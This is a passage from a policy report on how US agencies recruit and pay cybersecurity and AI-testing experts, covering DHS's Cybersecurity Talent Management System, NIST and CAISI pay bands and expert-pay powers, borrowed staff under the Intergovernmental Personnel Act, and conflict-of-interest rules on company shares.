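The system opened almost seven years after the law passed. In 2019 DHS still planned to launch it in early 2020, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019). An audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) found that the department had not met legal requirements to assess its cybersecurity workforce and develop a strategy for it. Officials had to collect staffing data by hand from the department's agencies. It is difficult for a department to design jobs and salaries around skills when it doesn't fully know what skills its employees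 already have.

DHS also had to build everything that OPM normally supplies. It needed specialists in pay design, labour-market analysis and test development, and it had to write a separate technical test for each specialism. It received about $49 million for this work in fiscal years 2016 to 2020 and another $13 million in 2021. The total before the system opened was $62 million, or about $328,000 for each of the 189 people hired by May 2024, excluding salaries and later running costs. The department asked for a further $16 million for fiscal 2022.

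Once the system opened, managers had to learn a second set of personnel rules. Angie Bailey, the department's personnel chief until late 2021, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022) that the slow pace did not surprise her. She attributed it to the many small differences that come with a brand new system. Managers could also keep using the old system, and those with urgent vacancies had good reason to do so. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency and the main user of CTMS, hired 516 people in the year before April 2023, while CTMS had brought in about 80 since its launch.

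Security clearances slowed hiring further, and CTMS does not speed them up. One former CISA specialist told CBS News that she waited 13 months between her offer letter and her first day.

Hysen accepted much of the criticism. He told the committee that "it took us too long" to launch the system and begin hiring, and that hiring had fallen short of the department's targets. He defended the scale of the project, arguing that removing one step from the hiring process or adding a pay grade would not have made DHS competitive. That is a fair defence of higher salaries for leading experts, but it is less convincing for junior and mid-career staff whose pay is close to the General Schedule, since DHS could have given them a skills test without creating a new pay system.

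### The dismissals of 2025

The three-year probation period left almost every recruit vulnerable when the Trump administration began dismissing probationary staff. The first CTMS recruit joined in about May 2022, so none could have completed three years by February 2025. That month CISA dismissed 130 probationary employees, more than 4% of its workforce, according to CBS News' *Cybersecurity agency's top recruits decimated by DOGE cuts*. A former personnel employee who had compiled the list of probationary staff told CBS News that it included more than 100 CTMS recruits.

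CISA said it had 142 employees in the system, the latest published headcount, but did not say how many it had dismissed. The figure covers only CISA. Kelly Shaw, one of the first recruits, had 12 years of government service and managed a programme that detects intruders in the networks of power grids, pipelines and water systems. She lost her job a few months before reaching three years in the system.

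In March, CISA was trying to contact dismissed probationary employees to reinstate them after a court order, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA works to contact probationary employees for reinstatement after court order* (2025). Some may not have returned. Shaw told CBS News that she would return, but the agency would have to earn back her trust.

New hires serve three years of probation instead of the usual one, which gives DHS more time to judge people it hired through tests. That is a reasonable aim for a new selection method. But experienced specialists would have to leave secure jobs for three years of weak protection, and candidates know that the government fired many probationary employees in 2025.

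### Where the system stands now

DHS has kept and extended the system. By 2026, five parts of the department were hiring through it: CISA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the policy office and the chief information officer's office. The June 2026 notice also lists jobs at the Secret Service. That agency also still uses the General Schedule. Two months earlier, its *IT Cybersecurity Specialist (INF/CDA)* (2026) offered a GS-14 job in Washington.

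ICE has become an enthusiastic user of CTMS. Its acting chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said in November 2025 that the system "definitely pays" cybersecurity staff "what they're worth" and that anyone who passes the exam is well qualified (Nextgov/FCW, *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program*, 2025).

CISA has said that it will rely on the system once its retention payments end, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that General Schedule employees had no direct way to convert and would have to compete for CTMS jobs as outside applicants do. CISA cannot change this because DHS headquarters runs the system. Pay could also be an obstacle, because a GS-14 employee at step 1 in Washington with a 25% retention payment earns about $179,900, slightly more than the typical starting range for a staff specialist. Some people would therefore need a principal specialist's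 job to avoid a pay cut.

The department's inspector general found that only several hundred people had joined through CTMS since 2021, compared with an original estimate of 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. The inspector general blamed the department's wider trouble in hiring cybersecurity and AI staff on inconsistent practices between its agencies, lower pay than companies offer and complex clearance requirements. CTMS addresses pay and gives the agencies that use it a common process, but it does not change the clearance requirements.

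Security clearances still slow hiring. In September 2026, about 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for one (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA needs them to rebuild core teams after the previous year's cuts (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). CISA also hires by other routes, so the figure of 250 is not a count of CTMS recruits. The Government Accountability Office may provide better numbers if it agrees to study the cuts. Five House Democrats requested the study in August, saying that Congress knew too little about what had changed (Geller 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

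### Whether the recruits were better or stayed longer

No published evaluation compares CTMS recruits with General Schedule colleagues in similar jobs. The department's best statistic is a two-year retention rate of 94%, which Hysen compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry. He did not say how DHS had calculated it, and it is hard to see how it could be a true two-year rate. When he testified in June 2024, only people hired by June 2022 could have stayed for two years. There were no more than about four of them, and a rate that rounds to 94% requires a group of at least 16.

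DHS may instead have counted everyone it had hired and worked out how many were still there. Most had joined recently, so they had had little time to leave. Hysen said the department needed more data over a longer period. Comparing CTMS retention with the technology industry's also doesn't show whether CTMS works better than the General Schedule, because federal employees in general may change jobs less often than company staff.

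The evidence on recruits' quality consists of examples. Hysen described one recruit who took less than nine months to set up a system for testing networks remotely, cutting the related costs by 70%, and another whose work led to a provisional patent. Others wrote CISA's plan for securing open-source software and built a tool that unlocks files encrypted by a new strain of ransomware. These are real achievements, but the official responsible for promoting the pay system chose them, and General Schedule staff may have done equally good work.

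A fair test would compare the salaries, performance reviews and voluntary resignations of people with similar experience on the same CISA teams. DHS has the records to do this. The comparison would have to exclude the 2025 dismissals, because they had nothing to do with how attractive the jobs were.

### What could be reused for AI staff

The supervised technical test is the easiest part of the system to copy. It gives managers evidence of skill that a résumé cannot, and one result can be used for several vacancies for a year. Agencies hiring AI staff would need their own exam, though, and experts would have to revise it often as models changed. The June 2026 notice invites AI specialists to apply, but the exam covers cybersecurity and applicants' résumés must show cybersecurity experience. A machine-learning researcher with no security background could fail despite being excellent at testing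 models.

Setting pay by skill would also suit AI work, where a young researcher may know more about a new method than a colleague with 15 years' service. To pay for that knowledge, an agency would have to drop the link DHS has kept between level and years of experience.

Building a separate pay system for a small team would make little sense. If an agency spent the same $62 million to recruit 50 model testers, the system would cost $1.24 million per recruit before salaries, compared with $31,000 per recruit if it hired 2,000. Several agencies would therefore do better to share one system, but the 2014 law covers only cybersecurity jobs at DHS. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, could not use CTMS without new legislation, although its parent agency already has its own pay bands.

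DHS has also hired AI staff faster, on a smaller scale. In February 2024 it announced an AI Corps of 50 people to help its agencies use the technology. By late June, more than 6,000 people had applied, seven had started work and another 19 were completing their entry checks. CTMS, by comparison, hired one person in its first six months. The comparison is not quite fair, because the AI Corps had the secretary's personal backing and only 50 places to fill. But it suggests that an agency that needs staff quickly should begin hiring under the authorities it already has, and add its own tests and pay levels as it learns which ones it needs.

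## Pay bands and above-scale pay for US government AI testers

CAISI cannot use Homeland Security's pay system, but its parent agency, NIST, has its own. NIST's Alternative Personnel Management System began as an experiment in 1988, and Congress made it permanent in 1996. It replaces the General Schedule's grades with wide pay bands and gives managers more freedom over starting salaries, but keeps the General Schedule's ceiling of $197,200. A separate authority lets NIST exceed that ceiling and pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's official salary.

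### How the bands work

A notice in the Federal Register (1997) sets out the whole system, which sorts jobs into four career paths with five pay bands each. CAISI's technical staff are in the scientific and engineering path (code ZP). NIST's *2026 dcb pay chart* (2026) gives the salary ranges for Washington, and its *2026 sf pay chart* (2026) gives those for San Francisco, where CAISI has its other office.

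| Band | General Schedule grades | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZP-III | GS-11 and GS-12 | $85,447 to $133,142 | $93,358 to $145,468 |
| ZP-IV | GS-13 and GS-14 | $121,785 to $187,093 | $133,060 to $197,200 |
| ZP-V | GS-15 | $169,279 to $197,200 | $184,950 to $197,200 |

Each band runs from the bottom of its lowest General Schedule grade to the top of its highest, including locality pay, and a manager can choose any salary in that range. An agency on the General Schedule that hires someone in Washington for GS-13 work can pay them at most $158,322, even if it starts them above step 1. NIST could offer the same person up to $187,093, because GS-13 and GS-14 work fall in one band.

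Bands also make it easier to create a job. A NIST manager uses a menu-driven program to classify the job and produce its description, instead of asking a classifier to compare the duties with OPM's standards. NIST's own standards describe each band by its general duties and the knowledge and skills it requires. Like a grade, though, the band depends on the work rather than the candidate.

The 1986 law behind the experiment required NIST to commission surveys of private-sector pay and calculate how much its own pay had to rise to keep up. The law guaranteed only the smaller of that increase and the average General Schedule raise. NIST could give larger raises if it had money to spare, but no band could exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, now $197,200, even if a survey found that AI experts earned more in the private sector.

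Supervisors can normally earn up to 6% more than their band's maximum, but in San Francisco those at the top of either senior band get nothing extra because of the pay ceiling.

### Raises for performance

NIST replaced the General Schedule's step increases with performance-based raises. According to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2005), a supervisor weights each part of an employee's job, with the weights adding up to 10, and judges the employee's work on each part. These judgments determine which of six ratings the employee receives. To be rated an "exceptional contributor", an employee must exceed expectations on parts of the job worth at least 8 of the 10 points and be fully successful on the rest.

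Each year NIST's director sets the unit for performance raises as a percentage of the midpoint salary in each band. Exceptional contributors get five units, superior contributors three and significant contributors one. Employees rated simply "contributor" get no performance raise, but they receive the annual General Schedule increase and can receive a bonus. Employees with the two lowest ratings get neither the annual increase nor a bonus.

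Suppose the director sets the unit at 1%. The midpoint of ZP-IV in Washington is $154,439, so one unit is worth $1,544.

| Rating every year | Annual raise | Years from the bottom of ZP-IV to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | $7,722 | 9 |
| Superior | $4,633 | 15 |
| Significant | $1,544 | 43 |

These figures exclude general pay increases, which raise the whole band. At that percentage, even an outstanding tester would need nine years of raises to reach the salary a manager could have offered at hiring. The starting salary matters far more than the raises to a researcher who plans to stay two or three years.

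Staff at the top of their band get no performance raise. The 2005 rules required NIST to pay the best-rated of them an equivalent bonus, but NIST removed that requirement in 2012, and bonuses are now optional. NIST can also pay a recruitment or retention allowance of up to 25% of salary, within the same $253,100 limit on total pay that applies to most federal employees.

The evidence on the system is favourable but old. According to NIST's 2005 notice, OPM's evaluation covering 1988 to 1995 found that NIST had become more competitive for talent and had kept more of its top performers than a comparison group. This suggests that flexible starting salaries and performance raises helped a government laboratory compete for physicists and engineers in the 1990s, but AI companies were not then offering researchers $685,000 before shares.

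### A CAISI vacancy in 2026

In February 2026, CAISI advertised for a "member of technical staff", a job title that AI companies also use. The job was on its Frontier Assessment team, which measures what the most capable American and foreign models can do. A copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) on a job site gives the salary as $121,785 to $197,200, which runs from the bottom of ZP-IV to the top of ZP-V on the official Washington pay chart. Two months earlier, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a similar CAISI job at $120,579 to $195,200, the equivalent range under the 2025 pay tables.

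The advertised range covers two pay bands, ZP-IV and ZP-V. ZP-IV requires a year of work comparable to GS-12, such as AI research or building software systems. ZP-V requires a year comparable to GS-14 that includes leading technical teams and projects. An engineer who qualifies only for ZP-IV can earn at most $187,093 in Washington, even though the advertised range goes higher.

NIST's official notice for the job shows how the hire runs:

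1. The applicant submits a résumé of no more than two pages. NIST ignores anything after the second page.
2. Personnel staff check for relevant experience. A degree cannot replace it.
3. Everyone who meets the minimum requirements goes to the hiring manager, without ranking or veterans' preference.
4. The manager selects someone, and may make further selections from the same notice.
5. The appointment is for a fixed term, which NIST can extend to four years without another competition.

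The application also includes the usual four essay questions, but they are optional and unscored. Applicants must certify that they did not use an AI model to write the answers.

NIST can hire without ranking candidates because it has its own direct-hire authority. The 1997 rules required ranking whenever there were more than three qualified candidates. CAISI officially classifies its testers as information technology specialists. NIST extended its direct-hire authority to that occupation, at band III and above, in 2019, according to Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology April 11, 2019* (2019).

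Because the job of evaluating frontier models is classified as information technology work, applicants must show competence in "customer service", which OPM requires of every information technology specialist. But each CAISI team adds requirements more relevant to the work. In its notice for the Agent Security team, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI systems, NIST accepts expertise in machine-learning research, in software for AI models or in cybersecurity. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) calls for peer-reviewed publications.

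Job security is weak. According to the notice, recruits may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which NIST must end their employment unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest.

### Experts outside the pay laws

In August 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act allowed NIST to hire outside its pay bands. Under section 275 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of commerce can appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff without following the usual laws on appointment, classification and pay. NIST would not need to advertise such a job, assign it to a band or rank applicants. The secretary can set basic pay up to the vice president's official salary, which is $292,300 in 2026.

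| Way of paying a NIST expert | Highest salary in 2026 | Limit on numbers | Gap with OpenAI's highest researcher salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay bands | $197,200 | None in the pay system | 71% |
| Senior scientific or technical post at a certified agency | $228,000 | OPM allots the posts | 67% |
| Critical position pay, without presidential approval for more | $253,100 | 800 across the government | 63% |
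| Critical technical expert | $292,300 | 15 at NIST | 57% |

The gaps compare base salaries only, using the top of OpenAI's range, $685,000. A critical technical expert could earn $47,300 more than the bottom of that range, $245,000. This is the only route in the table that could clearly pay more than OpenAI's lowest researcher salary without OPM's approval.

The limit of 15 applies to all of NIST, which also does research in physics, chemistry, engineering and other fields. If NIST's director gave CAISI five of the places, they might be enough for the leaders of its main testing teams but not for the engineers who build and run the tests. Nothing in CAISI's job advertisements suggests that it uses the power for ordinary recruitment. The three that state a salary, from December 2025 and February 2026, all have a maximum at the General Schedule ceiling.

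The power expires on 9 August 2027. Section 275 does not specify whether experts appointed before then would keep their salaries, which would matter to a candidate considering a three-year appointment. Unless Congress renews it, the power will become less useful as that date approaches, even if NIST still has places to fill.

High salaries can also leave a few experts earning more than their superiors. The law sets the pay of NIST's director at level III of the Executive Schedule, officially $209,600 in 2026, so an expert paid the maximum would earn $82,700 more than the director. Companies often pay a leading engineer more than a manager, but government agencies rarely do. A director who had to defend such a salary to Congress might hesitate to approve it.

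The Department of Defense has comparable powers to appoint highly qualified experts, under section 9903 of title 5, and scientists and engineers at its research agency, DARPA, under section 4092 of title 10. Both powers are for fixed-term appointments. DARPA's approach suits research projects that end after a few years, but a testing body has to compare each new AI model with earlier ones, so it needs some staff who stay long enough to remember how the earlier tests worked.

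### Proposals in Congress

In a June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed establishing CAISI in law and letting the secretary of commerce pay its technical staff up to the vice president's salary. The draft copies the wording of NIST's existing power but sets no limit on the number of experts at CAISI. For the rest of NIST, it would remove both the limit of 15 and the 2027 expiry date.

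The new section on CAISI, including CAISI's own hiring power, would expire three years after becoming law. NIST's wider hiring power would continue, and CAISI could presumably keep hiring experts under it if CAISI was still part of NIST. The draft does not specify what would happen to people already appointed under CAISI's own power.

The draft would also give CAISI much more work, with 27 duties ranging from evaluating foreign models to licensing the organisations that would audit AI developers. To pay for this, it authorises $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but CAISI could not spend any of that money until Congress passed a separate appropriation. Fifty experts on the maximum salary would cost $14.6 million a year before benefits, or about 15% of the authorised amount.

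Fees could also provide money. Obernolte and Trahan would let CAISI charge the auditing organisations and large AI developers enough to recover its costs, and spend the proceeds without waiting for an appropriation. This would make salaries less dependent on the yearly budget. Companies would be helping to pay the people who assess them, but the government would set the fees by regulation, and a company could not withhold them because it disliked a test result. CAISI would have to write that regulation first, so fees would not help it hire its first new experts.

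The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 without these provisions. As introduced, the bill did not mention CAISI and gave most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, with no special hiring authority, no authorised funding and a much narrower power to charge fees. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety frameworks and on licensing auditors. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, so staff recruited in the ordinary way might miss the first half of that period.

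A new office outside NIST would not automatically get NIST's pay bands or its 15 expert places. Commerce could lend it staff or use the government-wide supplements, but the bill was still worse on pay than the June draft. This is a serious weakness because the under secretary's staff would have to judge technical reports written by much better-paid people.

### Whether a higher ceiling helps without more money

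Raising the pay ceiling costs nothing in itself, but an agency with a fixed payroll usually has to employ fewer people to pay the higher salaries, as it does with pay supplements.

A team of 20 testers in Washington, all earning the midpoint of ZP-IV, would cost $3.09 million a year in salaries. Within the same budget, the agency could hire five experts at $292,300 each and ten testers at the midpoint, for a team of 15. Each expert would earn about 1.9 times as much as a tester.

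Higher pay could still be worth the cost. One person who knows how to get the best performance out of a model may find a dangerous capability that several less experienced testers would miss. The case is strongest for a few jobs where a poor choice would spoil everyone else's work, such as designing the tests or leading the cybersecurity team, and weaker for jobs that need many people, such as checking thousands of test results.

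Even without a larger budget, a higher ceiling can also help an agency that cannot fill one or two jobs at $197,200. Paying the maximum would cost $95,100 more per job, which unspent salaries from other vacancies might cover.

Even if the government paid AI testers as much as the vice president, their total compensation would be far below what companies offer with shares included. For the senior researcher in the earlier comparison, raising the government salary from $197,200 to the vice president's $292,300 would narrow the gap in total compensation from 88% to about 82%. At the higher salary, the gap would be about 50% for someone who could otherwise earn OpenAI's lowest researcher salary plus shares at the London office's average ratio.

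CAISI also has problems besides pay. By the end of September 2026, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of its teams as not hiring. A higher pay ceiling doesn't help a team recruit if it has no open jobs. CAISI had also lost two prominent figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, that summer.

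Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

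The halt to publication matters for recruitment because the centre has offered researchers the chance to publish as part of what makes up for not earning a company salary. Candidates for the Applied Systems vacancy were asked for a record of peer-reviewed work and promised that they would write papers and publicise their findings. For a university researcher, an extra $95,100 a year may not make up for being unable to publish, especially if they want to return to a university afterwards.

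## Borrowed staff and term appointments

A US federal agency that cannot match an expert's salary can sometimes borrow the expert from an employer that continues to pay it. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) allows a university or non-profit to lend staff to an agency for up to four years. The expert keeps their salary, pension and right to return to their job, and federal pay ceilings need not apply. A term appointee also serves for a fixed period, but as a federal employee on federal pay.

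### Who can lend staff

The current regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), allows universities, federally funded research centres, and state, local and tribal governments to lend staff. Non-profits can also lend staff if one of their main functions is providing advice, research or education to public bodies. Ordinary companies are not eligible, so an agency cannot use the Act to borrow an engineer from a bank or a chip maker.

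A non-profit has to prove its status to only one agency, because other agencies can rely on that agency's certification. The employee must have worked for the lending organization in a career position for at least 90 days, so an engineer who leaves a company for a career position at a university becomes eligible after that period. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* excludes students who work as research assistants, which rules out many doctoral students in machine learning.

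### How an assignment runs

Most assignments start with a personal or professional contact. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined borrowing at the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), and found that they seldom advertised for candidates, which gives outsiders little chance to compete. Officials at all four said borrowing was quicker than hiring, though GAO did not measure the time saved. Borrowed staff go through the same background checks as permanent recruits, so the Act does not shorten the wait for a clearance.

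The agency, the lender and the employee then sign a written agreement. It sets out the goals of the assignment, the employee's duties and salary, how the two organisations will split the cost, and the employee's right to return to the old job or a comparable one. OPM does not have to approve it.

An assignment can last two years, and the parties can extend it for two more. After four continuous years, the employee must return to the lender for at least 12 months before another assignment. Either organisation can end the arrangement early. It ends automatically if the employee leaves the lender, so a professor who quits the university to join a company also leaves the agency. OPM tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs.

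The Act allows two kinds of assignment, with very different effects on pay.

| | Detail | Temporary appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Employer during the assignment | The lender, for most purposes | The federal agency |
| Who pays the salary | The lender | The agency |
| Salary | The lender's rate, raised if it is below the federal minimum for the post | The federal rate for the post |
| What the agency can reimburse | All, part or none of salary and benefits | Pension and insurance contributions that the lender stops paying, but not salary |

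The pay table does not apply to a detail because the agency reimburses an organisation instead of paying an employee. All the assignments GAO examined at the four agencies were details.

### A professor who earns more than the ceiling

Suppose an agency in Washington wants a computer science professor who earns $224,000. On a temporary appointment at GS-15, the professor could earn at most $197,200, a pay cut of $26,800. On a detail, the professor keeps the full salary. The university's benefits cost another $69,440 if they come to 31% of salary, the average for borrowed staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2012. The agency and the university can split the total of $293,440 in several ways.

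| Arrangement | Agency pays | University pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement | $293,440 | Nothing |
| University contributes 10% | $264,096 | $29,344 |
| University contributes 15% | $249,424 | $44,016 |
| No reimbursement | Nothing | $293,440 |

At the 26% benefit rate NSF uses for its permanent staff, a federal employee at the pay ceiling would cost about $248,500. If the university contributes 15%, the agency pays about as much for the professor as for a federal employee who earns $26,800 less. Travel and living expenses are extra.

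Under the Act, borrowed staff can earn only what their home employer already pays them, and universities pay much less than AI companies. The highest salary among NSF's borrowed staff in 2017 was about $311,000. That is more than the vice president's official salary today but less than half of OpenAI's highest base salary for researchers.

### What borrowed staff cost the National Science Foundation

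NSF, which funds university research, has long been among the heaviest users of the Act. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) found that it had between 162 and 190 borrowed staff at the end of each fiscal year from 2008 to 2017. They made up about 12% of its workforce and 17% of its staff costs. In 2017, 63 of the 162 borrowed staff earned more than $187,000, then the maximum for senior federal executives, and their average salary was about $224,000. Thirty-six of those 63 worked in the computing and engineering directorates, where NSF said federal salaries were least competitive.

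Each borrowed employee cost $36,448 more a year than a permanent one, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013). Salary accounted for $16,420 of the difference, living expenses for $7,819, research trips for $5,856 and benefits for $4,278. The rest replaced lost consulting income and covered some state taxes.

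The auditors probably overstated the salary difference. They counted the amounts by which borrowed employees' salaries exceeded the average for permanent staff in similar posts, but subtracted nothing for borrowed employees who earned less than that average. But they also left out the work of recruiting replacements, and they compared a living allowance that NSF pays every year with moving costs that it pays once. The true figure could be higher or lower than $36,448.

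They also excluded the time borrowed staff spent away from their NSF duties. NSF let its staff spend up to 50 days a year, about a fifth of a working year, on their own research, and 93% of the borrowed staff did so. This helps a professor keep a laboratory going. An agency that has to test a model before its release would find it harder to spare someone for one day in five.

Borrowing staff also eased the pressure on NSF's payroll, because NSF reimbursed their home employers from research programme funds and paid its own employees from a separate appropriation. An agency that can do the same does not have to choose between a few expensive experts and a larger team, but it has less programme money for other things. OPM warns that using assignments to get round limits on staff numbers goes against the spirit of the assignment programme.

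### Sharing the cost

NSF's policy was once to ask lenders to pay at least 15% of salary and benefits. The 2013 audit found that NSF routinely departed from some of its own rules for limiting costs, and recommended more remote work and larger contributions from lenders. In fiscal 2017 NSF began requiring a 10% contribution for new assignments and stopped compensating staff for lost consulting income. The total cost of its borrowed staff fell by 12% that year, partly because there were fewer of them, and the cost per person fell by about 5%.

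The Department of Energy asks institutions that lend it staff to contribute at least 15%. In the nine agreements GAO reviewed, seven lenders paid this, saving the department an average of $33,000 each. GAO's sample could not show how many lenders refused and never signed an agreement. NASA set a 10% contribution in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of the universities it worked with could not afford it. A compulsory contribution favours rich universities.

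### Borrowing at the Defense Department

The Defense Department borrows few people for its size. Between fiscal 2016 and 2020, the Army began 174 assignments, the Navy 84, DARPA (the department's research agency) 33, and the Air Force 12. In each year, borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at every agency GAO examined.

DARPA sets its own limit on the salaries it reimburses, which was $181,500 in 2020. Its officials called this limit one of the biggest barriers to borrowing staff. They exceeded it in two of the 11 agreements GAO reviewed, to match the experts' pay at their home institutions, and in a third the lender agreed to share the cost. An agency's own policy can thus restore the pay ceiling that the Act would have let it avoid.

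Nobody knows how many people the whole government borrows. The Department of Energy told GAO that 53 people had joined it on assignments between fiscal 2016 and June 2019, while OPM's database showed one. Agencies do not have to report details to OPM, and OPM rejected GAO's recommendation to collect the numbers, calling it an unnecessary burden. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970*, the last broad count, found 3,996 agreements by 36 agencies in fiscal years 1984 to 1988, or about 800 a year.

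### When borrowed staff run the agency

By October 2024, borrowed staff held six of NSF's eight assistant director posts and 18 of its 36 division director posts, according to *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026). OPM had clarified in 2022 that borrowed staff may lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but may not rate, discipline or reward federal employees. NSF continued to appoint them to supervisory posts. In August 2025, NSF's inspector general recommended that the agency resolve these arrangements.

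In a May memorandum, *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), NSF had already announced that borrowed staff would leave its senior executive posts within 30 days and that its temporary workforce would shrink from 368 to 70. Harvey (2025), in *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*, reported that the 368 included temporary federal employees as well as borrowed staff. Career staff now head seven of the eight directorates, and the eighth post was vacant in May 2026.

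An AI testing team could have the same problem on a smaller scale. A borrowed professor could design its tests and direct the work, but the team would still need a federal employee to manage its permanent staff.

### Borrowed AI experts

DARPA borrowed a programme manager from a federally funded research centre to start and run AI programmes. DARPA officials told GAO that one project led to major advances in voice recognition. The Army borrowed a university researcher to adapt robotic perception and intelligence for military medicine. Both did research, which universities and research centres also do, but testing a company's unreleased model is further from those institutions' usual work.

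Some of the first leaders of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, also came from universities. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Rob Reich of Stanford University a senior adviser and Adam Russell of the University of Southern California chief vision officer. Both universities can lend staff under the Act, but academics also join agencies by resigning or taking unpaid leave. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to get involved through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with non-profits, but did not mention IPA assignments by name.

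### Term appointments

Term appointments, which CAISI used for its 2026 vacancies, usually last one to four years. People from any employer can apply, including company staff, and a term employee can supervise colleagues. But the recruit has to resign or take leave from the old job, and federal pay limits apply.

NSF has used both borrowed staff and term appointments. Its Visiting Scientist, Engineer, and Educator programme gives academics temporary federal jobs for a year, extendable to two, while they take unpaid leave from their universities. Their salaries cannot exceed the federal maximum for the post. In 2017 NSF had 40 of these visitors and 162 borrowed staff, although both groups did similar work. The pay limit may explain part of the difference, but borrowed staff can also stay twice as long.

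### Exchanges with companies

Company employees who want to keep their jobs need a different legal route. The Defense Department's Public-Private Talent Exchange, under section 1599g of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets a company send an employee to the department for three months to two years, renewable up to four years in total. Because the company continues to pay the employee, the department does not have to match a private-sector salary. The company may not recover the cost through its federal contracts.

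The exchange would be poorly suited to testing AI models. The law bars visiting employees from accessing trade secrets and other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their own company. Under that rule, an engineer on loan from one AI developer could hardly examine a rival's unreleased model, and the public would have little reason to trust the engineer's tests of their own company's models. The engineer could more safely build testing software or train permanent staff.

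### The case for and against rotation

Rotation gives an agency people who have recently done the work they are judging. NSF uses it because working scientists know where their fields are heading. This matters even more in AI, where a testing method can be out of date within a year. Agencies also avoid committing to permanent salaries. Officials told GAO that temporary assignments were useful when they had money for an expert now but could not count on it later. Professors can take on a major federal project without giving up tenure.

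Borrowing staff and hiring for fixed terms leads to constant turnover. If every member of a 20-person team stays for two years, ten leave each year. If each post is empty for 87 days, the average federal hiring time, two or three posts are vacant at any moment. Four-year stays would halve both numbers. Departing staff also take knowledge with them, such as why an earlier test gave a strange result or which of a developer's explanations turned out to be wrong. NSF's staffing plan acknowledged that turnover made smooth handovers difficult. In 2018 GAO recommended that NSF work out how many borrowed and permanent staff it needed and evaluate what the borrowed staff contributed. NSF had not fully done either by May 2021.

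Rotation works best for a job with a natural end, such as designing a new test for biological risks. Running that test on each new model is better left to permanent staff. An agency can reduce what it loses when a borrowed expert leaves by having the expert work alongside a permanent employee and having the successor start early. The early start means the agency pays two people for one post during the overlap, a cost that the audits of NSF did not include.

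### Donors who pay for AI advisers

A non-profit can lend an expert to an agency without charge, which raises the question of who funds the non-profit. In October 2023 Politico reported that the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The IPA does not cover the offices of members of Congress, which take fellows under their own rules.

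Critics objected that Open Philanthropy, a donor with strong views on AI, was gaining influence over policy from inside the government. They argued that the fellows would shift attention from present harms such as discrimination to catastrophic future risks, and might favour licensing rules that protect the leading developers. Open Philanthropy's ties to some of those developers, including Anthropic, strengthened the objection.

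Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its donors do not choose the fellows or decide where they work. The host offices select the fellows and direct their work. Supporters of such programs say that without fellows, an office with no technical staff of its own would depend on company lobbyists, who also promote their own views.

Horizon's reply addresses the charge that donors give the fellows orders, but it is a weaker response to the worry about who applies, because a programme can attract people who share its funders' concerns without screening for them. This risk is greater when one donor pays for most of the outside experts in a field than when several donors with different views do.

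Agencies could remove most of the problem by reimbursing the lender for the expert's full salary, which would leave the donor with no salary to fund. OPM already advises that the organisation that benefits most from an assignment should bear the larger share of the cost, unless it cannot afford to, and an agency that gets a full-time AI expert is usually the main beneficiary. An agency that cannot pay could publish the lender's name, the source of the money and the expert's duties, so that outsiders can consider them when judging the advice.

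## Company shares and conflict-of-interest rules

A researcher who leaves an AI company for government may still have most of their wealth in its shares. US officials are barred from working on matters that affect their own holdings, so the researcher may have to sell shares, give up unvested ones, or avoid working on the models they know best. A higher federal salary does not remove this conflict.

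### The American rules

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026), a complaint by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), explains how the regulations define these terms. A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them. A test of one company's model would count, and so could a safety rule for the few companies that develop frontier models. Supervising staff who do the work also counts as taking part, so a team leader cannot avoid the ban by delegating.

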